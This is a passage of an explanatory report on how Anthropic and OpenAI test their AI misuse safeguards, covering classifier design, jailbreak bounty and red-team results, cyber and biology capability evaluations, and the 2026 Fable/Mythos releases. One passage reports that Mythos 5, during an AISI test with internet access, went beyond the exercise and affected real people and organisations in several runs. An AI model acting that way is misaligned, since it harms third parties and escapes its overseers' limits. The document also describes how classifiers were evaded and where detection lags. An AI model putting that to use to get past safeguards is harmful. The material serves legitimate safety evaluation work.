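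The most important new protection was a set of real-time classifiers. Anthropic initially aimed them only at biological weapons, although the threshold covers other kinds of weapons. Slower, more accurate classifiers searched past conversations for jailbreaks that the real-time ones had missed. Anthropic also offered outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hired companies to look for other jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It exempted some vetted users from the classifiers, which would otherwise have blocked their legitimate work. To make the model's parameters harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and introduced two-person authorisation.

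OpenAI made its decision under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities and safeguards in separate reports. Staff first compile a Capabilities Report by testing a low-refusal version of the model with the best available tools, and they treat the result as a lower bound. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached a threshold such as High, which in biology means meaningful help to novices. If it has, a Safeguards Report must describe how serious harm could occur, which protections address each route, how well they work and what risk remains. The group recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel Anthropic's policy.

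OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed capability results for ChatGPT agent. The helpful-only version did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It had the highest score on correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but still fell short of the median expert. SecureBio found it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining information from many sources. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried the model rated its knowledge as close to a specialist's, but thought its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

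OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold. It treated the model as High anyway because earlier models had come close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any one of them looking important. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking the same way.

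To justify release after these decisions, the companies needed safeguard tests to show that attackers would fail, or would need so much time and skill that few would succeed. In April 2025, OpenAI could still write that its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. If someone had quickly bypassed a model's refusals, the company could have answered that the model had little dangerous capability to expose. It gave up that argument for ChatGPT agent, as Anthropic had for Opus 4. A reassuring capability result, such as the unchanged virology score, could no longer make up for a weak safeguard test.

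### The Constitutional Classifiers experiments

Anthropic had begun collecting such evidence before Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trains its classifiers on artificial examples. A written "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden subjects, and a language model generates harmless and harmful conversations about them. One classifier checks the user's request, while the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

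To test a prototype, the researchers recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 actively took part, spending a total of about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The top reward was $15,000.

The researchers were looking for a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works reliably on the vast majority of queries in a field and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information. They reasoned that a method that worked only occasionally would be of little use to novices, who couldn't check the answers themselves. The test consisted of ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

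To grade participants' answers, the researchers put each question to unrestricted ("helpful-only") models and used a language model to turn the recurring details in their responses into a checklist. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted models' average on this checklist. With this grading, an empty answer earns nothing, and attackers don't lose marks for details that the model couldn't provide even without restrictions.

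None of the 113 reports submitted passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Some of the better scores overstated the attackers' success, because very long answers could earn points through length alone. One report appeared to succeed completely, but only because a software fault let a little more text through after a classifier had flagged the answer. It is fair not to count that against the classifiers, although the same fault in a public product would have been a real weakness.

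The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website. A filter that blocks almost half of all traffic should be hard to get past, so the attackers' failure is weak evidence about any filter a company could deploy. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the human attackers never worked on that version.

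Another of the paper's results supports CSET's suggestion of including an unguarded version for comparison. The researchers ran a sample of the participants' prompts on several versions of the model. Even the helpful-only version gave a passing answer only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the questions so much in trying to disguise them. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Since about 84% of the attacks would have failed with no safeguards, the last figure alone would exaggerate the safeguards' effect. The classifiers still made a large difference, removing about 96% of the successes that remained after refusal training.

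### From the prototype to Opus 4

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons and a different set of classifiers. This time some people succeeded. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four answered all eight. Those four each took an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. They had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader scored their answers as they worked. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of the grader's feedback.

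Anthropic points out that the jailbroken answers contained less than an unrestricted model's. Their average scores for the eight questions add up to about 69% of the unrestricted total, though they scored slightly higher on the second question (4.8 against 4.4). Participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, which Anthropic thinks explains much of the gap. The 69% is therefore a poor guide to what someone could get by continuing to work on one question.

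A small trial gives better evidence that jailbreaking a model can make its help worse. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to spend up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

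OpenAI's 2024 trial lacked this kind of comparison. Here the unrestricted model clearly helped, so the jailbreak group's poor result can't be explained by a lack of model ability. But with groups of eight, the trial could easily miss a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less.

None of the large human tests had used the classifiers that would guard Opus 4. The new classifiers were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might have been weaker than the ones tested. Anthropic ran automated tests on a release candidate, which blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier reward programme, compared with 93.1% for the older system. These tests used known attacks, so they didn't measure how well the system would block new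 ones. Human red-teamers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before release, and Anthropic said it had remedies for all of them.

Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak of the classifiers would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered this acceptable because it assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, but one day in ten over three months is still nine days, and Anthropic concedes that someone might get a good plan in a short time and then carry it out without further help.

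### Attacks on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on biology that has both harmless and dangerous uses. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model judged whether the content was safe. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content in a test that imitated ordinary traffic. The second model caught 84% of the forbidden content in a deliberately difficult test, and about a third of what it flagged there was acceptable. OpenAI could also ban users, and in a two-day trial of that process its staff banned every active red-teamer.

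Three groups of outsiders attacked the biological safeguards before launch.

| Testers | Conditions | Findings | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Pre-release product with early safeguards | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds | Fixed the problem or decided that the content was allowed |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities, which overcame some layers but not all | No specific repairs reported |
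| UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds, with inside information about the safeguards | Seven universal attacks | Fixed all seven |

The British institute had far more access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, the written reasoning of the monitoring models and internal guidance on biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could study others separately. The testers began with o3 and an older set of safeguards, and all seven of their attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

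An outsider would probably have needed much longer to find those attacks, and a company that had relied only on the biologists might have launched with all seven attacks still working. Inside access and skill at attacking AI systems therefore seem to have mattered more here than knowledge of pathogens. OpenAI planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing, so at launch the public had only OpenAI's own claim that the repairs worked.

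FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent was more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so a single failure in that monitoring could be serious.

OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help from the protected product. People with technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons, one without a language model and one with ChatGPT agent. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one weapon and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI designed the test to detect only a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The results make an effect of that size unlikely, especially for the second weapon, but do not rule out a smaller one.

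Because the safeguards were on, the quizzes couldn't measure the model's ability. They also show little about persistent misuse, because an hour is too short to test something that OpenAI expects to take weeks or months. OpenAI still cited them as its reason for thinking that users were unlikely to gather dangerous information bit by bit.

### Objections to the thresholds and the evidence

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's 2025 experiment looked only for a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on some questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, so participants did find such methods.

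The argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is that making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and so about a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Under the same assumptions, someone who needed help with only two steps would get both answers 36% of the time. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little help.

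A different complaint is that outsiders can't check whether the companies met their own standards. Anthropic's policy calls for safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The company took this to mean significantly obstructing the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It published a redacted version of its safeguards report, and OpenAI published only a summary of its report.

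*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from the week after the launch, objects that OpenAI never said whether it had put in place the security controls that a High model requires. It adds that the standard is so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it. This gap is serious because the tests of refusals and monitors are irrelevant if someone steals the model.

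OpenAI's framework also has an exception under which the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The argument for release would then rest partly on what attackers could already get elsewhere, which capability and safeguard tests of OpenAI's model cannot measure.

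*Risky Business*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, is more favourable. It praises OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence and for using outside testers, but leaves open whether the safeguards would prevent misuse in practice. Early classification seems to be the strongest part of both companies' decisions. Anthropic found that judging a model takes longer as it gets closer to a threshold, so a company that waited for proof could have a dangerous model on the market with weak protections for months.

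### The classifiers' 2026 successor

Later work at Anthropic showed that the original classifiers had been easier to defeat than the first experiment suggested. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system with separate classifiers for requests and answers, the same basic design that Anthropic had used for Opus 4. Attackers found ways to hide harmful material from classifiers that saw only one side of a conversation. These attacks often made the model less capable. One reduced Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another reduced it only to 49%. Because of this wide difference, the researchers worried that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capabilities less.

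They responded with a classifier that judges each answer together with the request. It needed more compute, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations on to it. In the final version, the first check uses the protected model's internal activity. Paid red-teamers attacked each system with eight questions, and an answer again needed at least half the unrestricted model's score to pass.

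| System | Attempts | Jailbreaks that passed on more than five questions | Of these, passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The attackers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks against the original design took an average of 27 hours to find. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which largely addresses the complaint about the first prototype.

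The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because people attacked it much less. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 jailbreaks that passed on more than five questions and 1.1 that passed on all eight. If the final version were no better than the original, testers would still find at most one of the first kind about 12% of the time, and none of the second kind about a third of the time. Whether testers find any jailbreaks also depends on who they are. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

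### The two frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic still compares its models with weapons thresholds. Its 2026 safeguard tests for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also covered newer cybersecurity classifiers.

OpenAI has applied its 2025 reasoning to a higher threshold, Critical, which is the level above High. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it committed OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them.

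According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter security but postponed much of the other work on the model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release.

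A Critical model needs safeguards while the company is still training it, so a test of the finished product comes too late. OpenAI has said it will revise its framework to cover both training and release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. For releases, the two kinds of evidence remain separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers capabilities and safeguards in different sections.

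## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model tested with and without safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that block most offensive cybersecurity work and some advanced biology. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights without those restrictions, and was at first available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software.

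The system card for the two products therefore contains both kinds of test on one model. Most of the capability results come from Mythos 5, and the attack results concern Fable 5's safeguards. The card also reports how often the classifiers detect offensive cyber work when nobody is hiding it. Anthropic's main claim about Fable 5's cyber risk depends heavily on that result.

### One set of weights, two products

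When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the app tells the user. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model before Fable 5. Developers who use Fable 5 in their own software get a refusal and the reason for it, unless they have turned on the same fallback. According to Anthropic, the new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier language models.

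In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which security professionals also do for legitimate reasons. They should allow benign work, such as fixing known bugs. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, fall between high-risk dual uses and benign work, and the classifiers block a large share of them too. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin makes it harder to get a harmful request through, but it also blocks more legitimate requests.

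Mythos 5 still has its refusal training, so it isn't a helpful-only model. Anthropic sent both products single harmful requests from 16 policy areas, such as violence and child safety. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. This test alone can't establish that the two products are equally safe, because the classifiers make a difference in a few technical fields that have little effect on a broad average.

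Some results carry over between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they share the same weights. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 for this reason. That is reasonable for the model's own tendencies, but what a malicious user can get from the model also depends on the classifiers.

Anthropic's two uses of "red teaming" appear in different chapters of the card. In the weapons chapter, red-teamers are biologists and chemists who rate how much a helpful-only model helps them. In the cyber chapter, they are people and programs trying to get past the classifiers. The card also applies the term to an exercise on protecting crops in which nobody played an adversary.

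### Cyber abilities with the safeguards off

Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with all the cyber safeguards off. It said it did this to show what the underlying model can do and because vetted partners get the model in this form. The capability results therefore apply directly to the model those partners use. The strength of Fable 5's classifiers doesn't affect the risk that a partner's employee misuses Mythos 5 or that someone steals a partner's login.

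| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: trials ending in a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model could at least write to memory it shouldn't | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

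In the Firefox test, the model received 50 groups of crashes from an older version of the browser. It had to turn one of the crashes into an exploit, an attack that makes the software run the attacker's code. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, with five trials per group. Opus 4.8 often gained some control over the program but rarely produced a working exploit. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a success was not a complete attack on someone's computer.

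ExploitBench breaks exploitation into 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos 5 reached the final milestone on more than half of them. The scores in the table come from runs where the testing software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Without those prompts, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44, so stopping early lowered its score only slightly.

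Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both score around 80% at reproducing a known flaw from a description, but Mythos 5 is much better at turning a flaw into a working attack. If someone got past Fable 5's classifiers, most of what they gained over Opus 4.8 would be in exploit development.

AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. No model had completed an attack on a similar network with basic security measures, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had managed in three of ten attempts. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

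These results could overstate or understate how well the model would do in real attacks. The networks had no human defenders to act on the alarms the model set off, and AISI told the model where to start and what to aim for. But AISI thought the model would probably have done better with a larger token budget.

Testing a model without safeguards also carries its own risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and Fable 5's cyber safeguards disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

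Anthropic's compliance framework has two levels of cyber risk. At the first, a model gives meaningful technical help but needs people to run large operations. At the second, it can run complete operations alone and develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at the first level, but thought its scores were high enough to justify extra classifiers.

### The biology and chemistry judgments

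Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers helping novices with known chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons, and is reached if a model can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although the automated tests gave a mixed picture:

- On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, the model scored 0.77 and 0.91. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
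- On virology questions with images, it scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221.
- When asked to design DNA that would get past gene synthesis companies' screening, it produced workable designs for two of ten viruses. Even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all ten.

The score of 0.77 was lower than Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the marking scheme gave credit for, and doesn't think the model had become less capable. As with earlier models, Anthropic would have assigned Mythos 5 to CB-1 by default unless there was compelling evidence against doing so, so it did not need the automated scores to prove that the model was dangerous.

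CB-2 was a much harder decision. The strongest evidence for it came from the crop exercise, in which six teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD and a language-model expert, spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary engineered disease of rice. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that work of this standard would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

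Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but that is hard to establish with only six teams. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance about one time in five. The result therefore doesn't show that the generalists were better, though it is evidence against a large specialist advantage. Because no teams worked without the model, we also can't tell how large the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it.

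Other trials gave weaker support. Five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. The plans looked plausible on paper, but the model couldn't solve the problems of testing and scaling them.

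Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement, which may partly have been a side effect of helpful-only training. Anthropic still thought the unrestricted model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it gave Fable 5 new classifiers that also restrict advanced biology research. It warned that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

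The card has a section on attacks against the new cyber classifiers but no equivalent for the biology classifiers. It describes in detail what the biology safeguards need to block, but gives much less evidence that they can block it.

### Attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic wrote realistic offensive tasks for its attack tests, including exploiting flaws, creating ransomware and taking over a target system. It made the tasks easy enough that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both weaker than Fable 5, could usually complete them. If an attack failed, the likely cause was therefore the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

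Most of the attackers below worked on these tasks, while AISI and an unnamed partner chose their own tests.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later, some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
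| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, and about five more looking for a universal one | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

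Two other companies had no success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one ransomware task, and ALICE completed none of its tasks, though it found that the classifiers handled borderline requests inconsistently.

The clearest comparison comes from the automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that tries to direct another model through a short cyber task and can start again when it gets blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its ordinary safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Opus 4.7's safeguards may have stopped some attempts, so the attacker could presumably have completed at least 73% with that model unguarded. If Fable 5 is at least as capable, its safeguards stopped the attacker from completing about 93% or more of the tasks it otherwise could have. Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a serious weakness, because some of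 the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses.

The bounty's far lower success rate, two in 100,000, isn't directly comparable because it was measured per attempt, while the automated rate was measured per task. Most of the bounty attempts may have been quick variations on the same failed idea, whereas the automated attacker could use hundreds of turns on each task. If people had made 1,000 attempts at each of 20 tasks and succeeded once, the success rate would be 0.005% per attempt and 5% per task.

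Anthropic gives several reasons to be cautious about the bounty. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, nor could they return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private competition was short and required participants to verify their identity or credentials, which limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. Both successful jailbreaks in the public competition were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

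Much of the evidence comes from Opus 4.8 because the public competition and most of the outside companies used it in place of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same main classifier but needed its own version of the first check, because that check reads the protected model's internal activity. Anthropic describes the two systems as similar but not identical.

The substitution might make Fable 5's safeguards look stronger than they are. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks degraded answers less in Anthropic's more capable models, so a disguised request that confuses Opus 4.8 might still get a good answer from Fable 5. The card reports no direct test of this. The private competition did target Fable 5, but its 2,000 submissions are too few to settle the question.

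AISI's result is the most worrying in the table. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but AISI had a partial jailbreak within hours. After two more days, AISI had still not got the model to complete long tasks reliably, so Anthropic's expectation had not clearly proved wrong. AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and was working on changes that might have made the model complete those tasks reliably. It called its findings interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the attack took, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks as they went.

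The unnamed partner's 0% doesn't contradict this. It tried jailbreaks that were already public, while AISI developed a new one.

### Detection when nobody is hiding

Anthropic also checked how often Fable 5's classifiers would flag the ExploitBench runs. The model made five attempts at each of 41 flaws with the reminders to keep going and five without, for a total of 410 runs. The classifiers flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. This 99% rate does not measure success against attackers, because the benchmark's task is openly to write an exploit, with no attempt to disguise the purpose.

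The figure measures how reliably the classifiers recognise undisguised offensive work. A good safeguard needs this, since a classifier that missed plain requests would be useless against disguised ones. But the figure is little evidence of how well the classifiers would detect requests disguised by someone who has studied how they work.

The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives no uplift over it. For this reason it published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5, so the conclusion is inferred from the classifiers' behaviour rather than measured.

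The inference is mostly sound for people who don't try to hide what they are doing. The three missed runs make little difference, because even if Fable 5 had matched Mythos 5's average in those three and Opus 4.8's in all the others, the overall average would have risen by only about 0.04 milestones out of 16.

The average of 27 turns before a classifier flags the conversation is a bigger gap in the argument, because the user works with the stronger model until then. On a task with a limit of 300 turns, 27 may not be enough to get far, but some of Anthropic's own attack tasks take only a few actions. The average also doesn't show how many runs went on much longer, or how much progress the model had made before the flag. If the conversation then passes to Opus 4.8, the weaker model might be able to build on that progress. Anthropic could have measured this by running Fable 5 with its fallback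 through ExploitBench and comparing the score with Opus 4.8's.

For people who try to hide their purpose, the claim depends on the attack tests, in which the safeguards were strong but not perfect. Suppose that one attempt in 20 at a Firefox exploit got past the classifiers and reached the full model, while Opus 4.8 handled the rest. At the success rates from the capability tests, the attacker would succeed 12.8% of the time (0.05 × 88.4% + 0.95 × 8.8%), a small average uplift over the 8.8% from using Opus 4.8 alone. A jailbreak that worked every time would raise the attacker's success rate from 8.8% to 88.4%.

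The one-in-20 figure is only an illustration, because the automated attacker's 5% came from easier tasks. Tasks that weaker models can do are good for measuring blocking, but they are also where Fable 5 adds least. The attacker that completed 5% of them with Fable 5 could have completed 57% by switching to Opus 4.8. Uplift depends on whether the safeguards also hold on tasks that only the stronger model does well. They may hold better there, since longer work gives the classifiers more to detect. But Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to produce a Firefox exploit despite similar safeguards. If the same jailbreak worked on Fable 5, it would give attackers access to a model that succeeds at this kind of task about ten times as often.

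The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Fable 5 probably gave little or no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8 to ordinary users and careless attackers, and getting more from it took skill and time. This claim applies only to the launch version, because Fable 5 had a new classifier when the two models returned in early July after a suspension (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

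### The 5.1 and 5.2 cards

In September 2026, Anthropic kept the basic layout for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic reports cyber capability with safeguards off in one section and attacks on the safeguards in another. The new model was stronger, producing working Firefox exploits in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%) and averaging 12.61 on ExploitBench.

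The most useful change is a separate section on what Anthropic calls coverage. It includes tests that measure whether the classifiers recognise harmful requests when nobody is trying to evade them, and how often they wrongly block defensive work. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on the harmful requests and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's had. In June, Anthropic had put the 407 flagged runs among the capability results, and a separate section makes such figures harder to mistake for evidence about attackers.

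Anthropic repeated the claim that its public model gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8, which remained the fallback. The claim fits the new version, Fable 5.1, less well because it lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic thinks helps defenders more than attackers. In the OSS-Fuzz test, which involves finding flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 triggered at least a crash on 78.7% of targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in June. If the classifiers let such work through, users get the stronger model's help with it. This uplift may well be good for security, but the claim would be more accurate if it covered only the work that the classifiers block.

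In June, Anthropic had mostly classified jailbreaks as task-specific or universal, but its later post on Fable 5's safeguards proposed a scale from 0 to 4 based on four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, however many tasks it unblocks. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a 2021 software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

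The scale makes sense, but it doesn't suit the easy tasks chosen for testing. A jailbreak on a task that older public models can do will tend to score low for capability gain, even if the same method would work on something harder. Testers would have to try it on harder tasks to find out. The September card reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical (level 4) jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This leaves open whether there were any at level 3.

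The results of the outside tests of Fable 5.1 also depend on what counts as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model and reported 11 possible breaks on four tasks. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that in all 11 the model had given only help that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of the sessions still ended with a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which would mean that Fable 5.1 contributed nothing important. It does not report a test of this, which could have been done by running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks.

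The September card's cyber chapter has no results from AISI, the tester that had made the most progress against Fable 5's launch safeguards. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The chapter has no bounty results either. Gray Swan, the company that ran the bounty with Anthropic, instead contributed an automated attacker, which got no working exploits in 24 scenarios and useful answers to two of 200 questions. Anthropic's own automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

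The models' third version followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos through verification programmes. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities. The system card's main chapters again covered weapons, cyber and general safeguards, in that order, and its alignment chapter included AISI testing.

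Readers comparing scores need to check which product each score is for. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives Fable's benchmark results with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise, so a low score on a biology or security test may reflect the classifiers rather than the model's ability.

Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In the latest biology exercise, participants worked on two scenarios, and 27 of 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But the graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not explained what kind of higher score would have changed it.

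## The June 2026 export order over a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to either model. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and officials considered this a threat to national security. Anthropic objected that the bypass gave the researchers no capability they couldn't have got from weaker models.

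### From release to takedown

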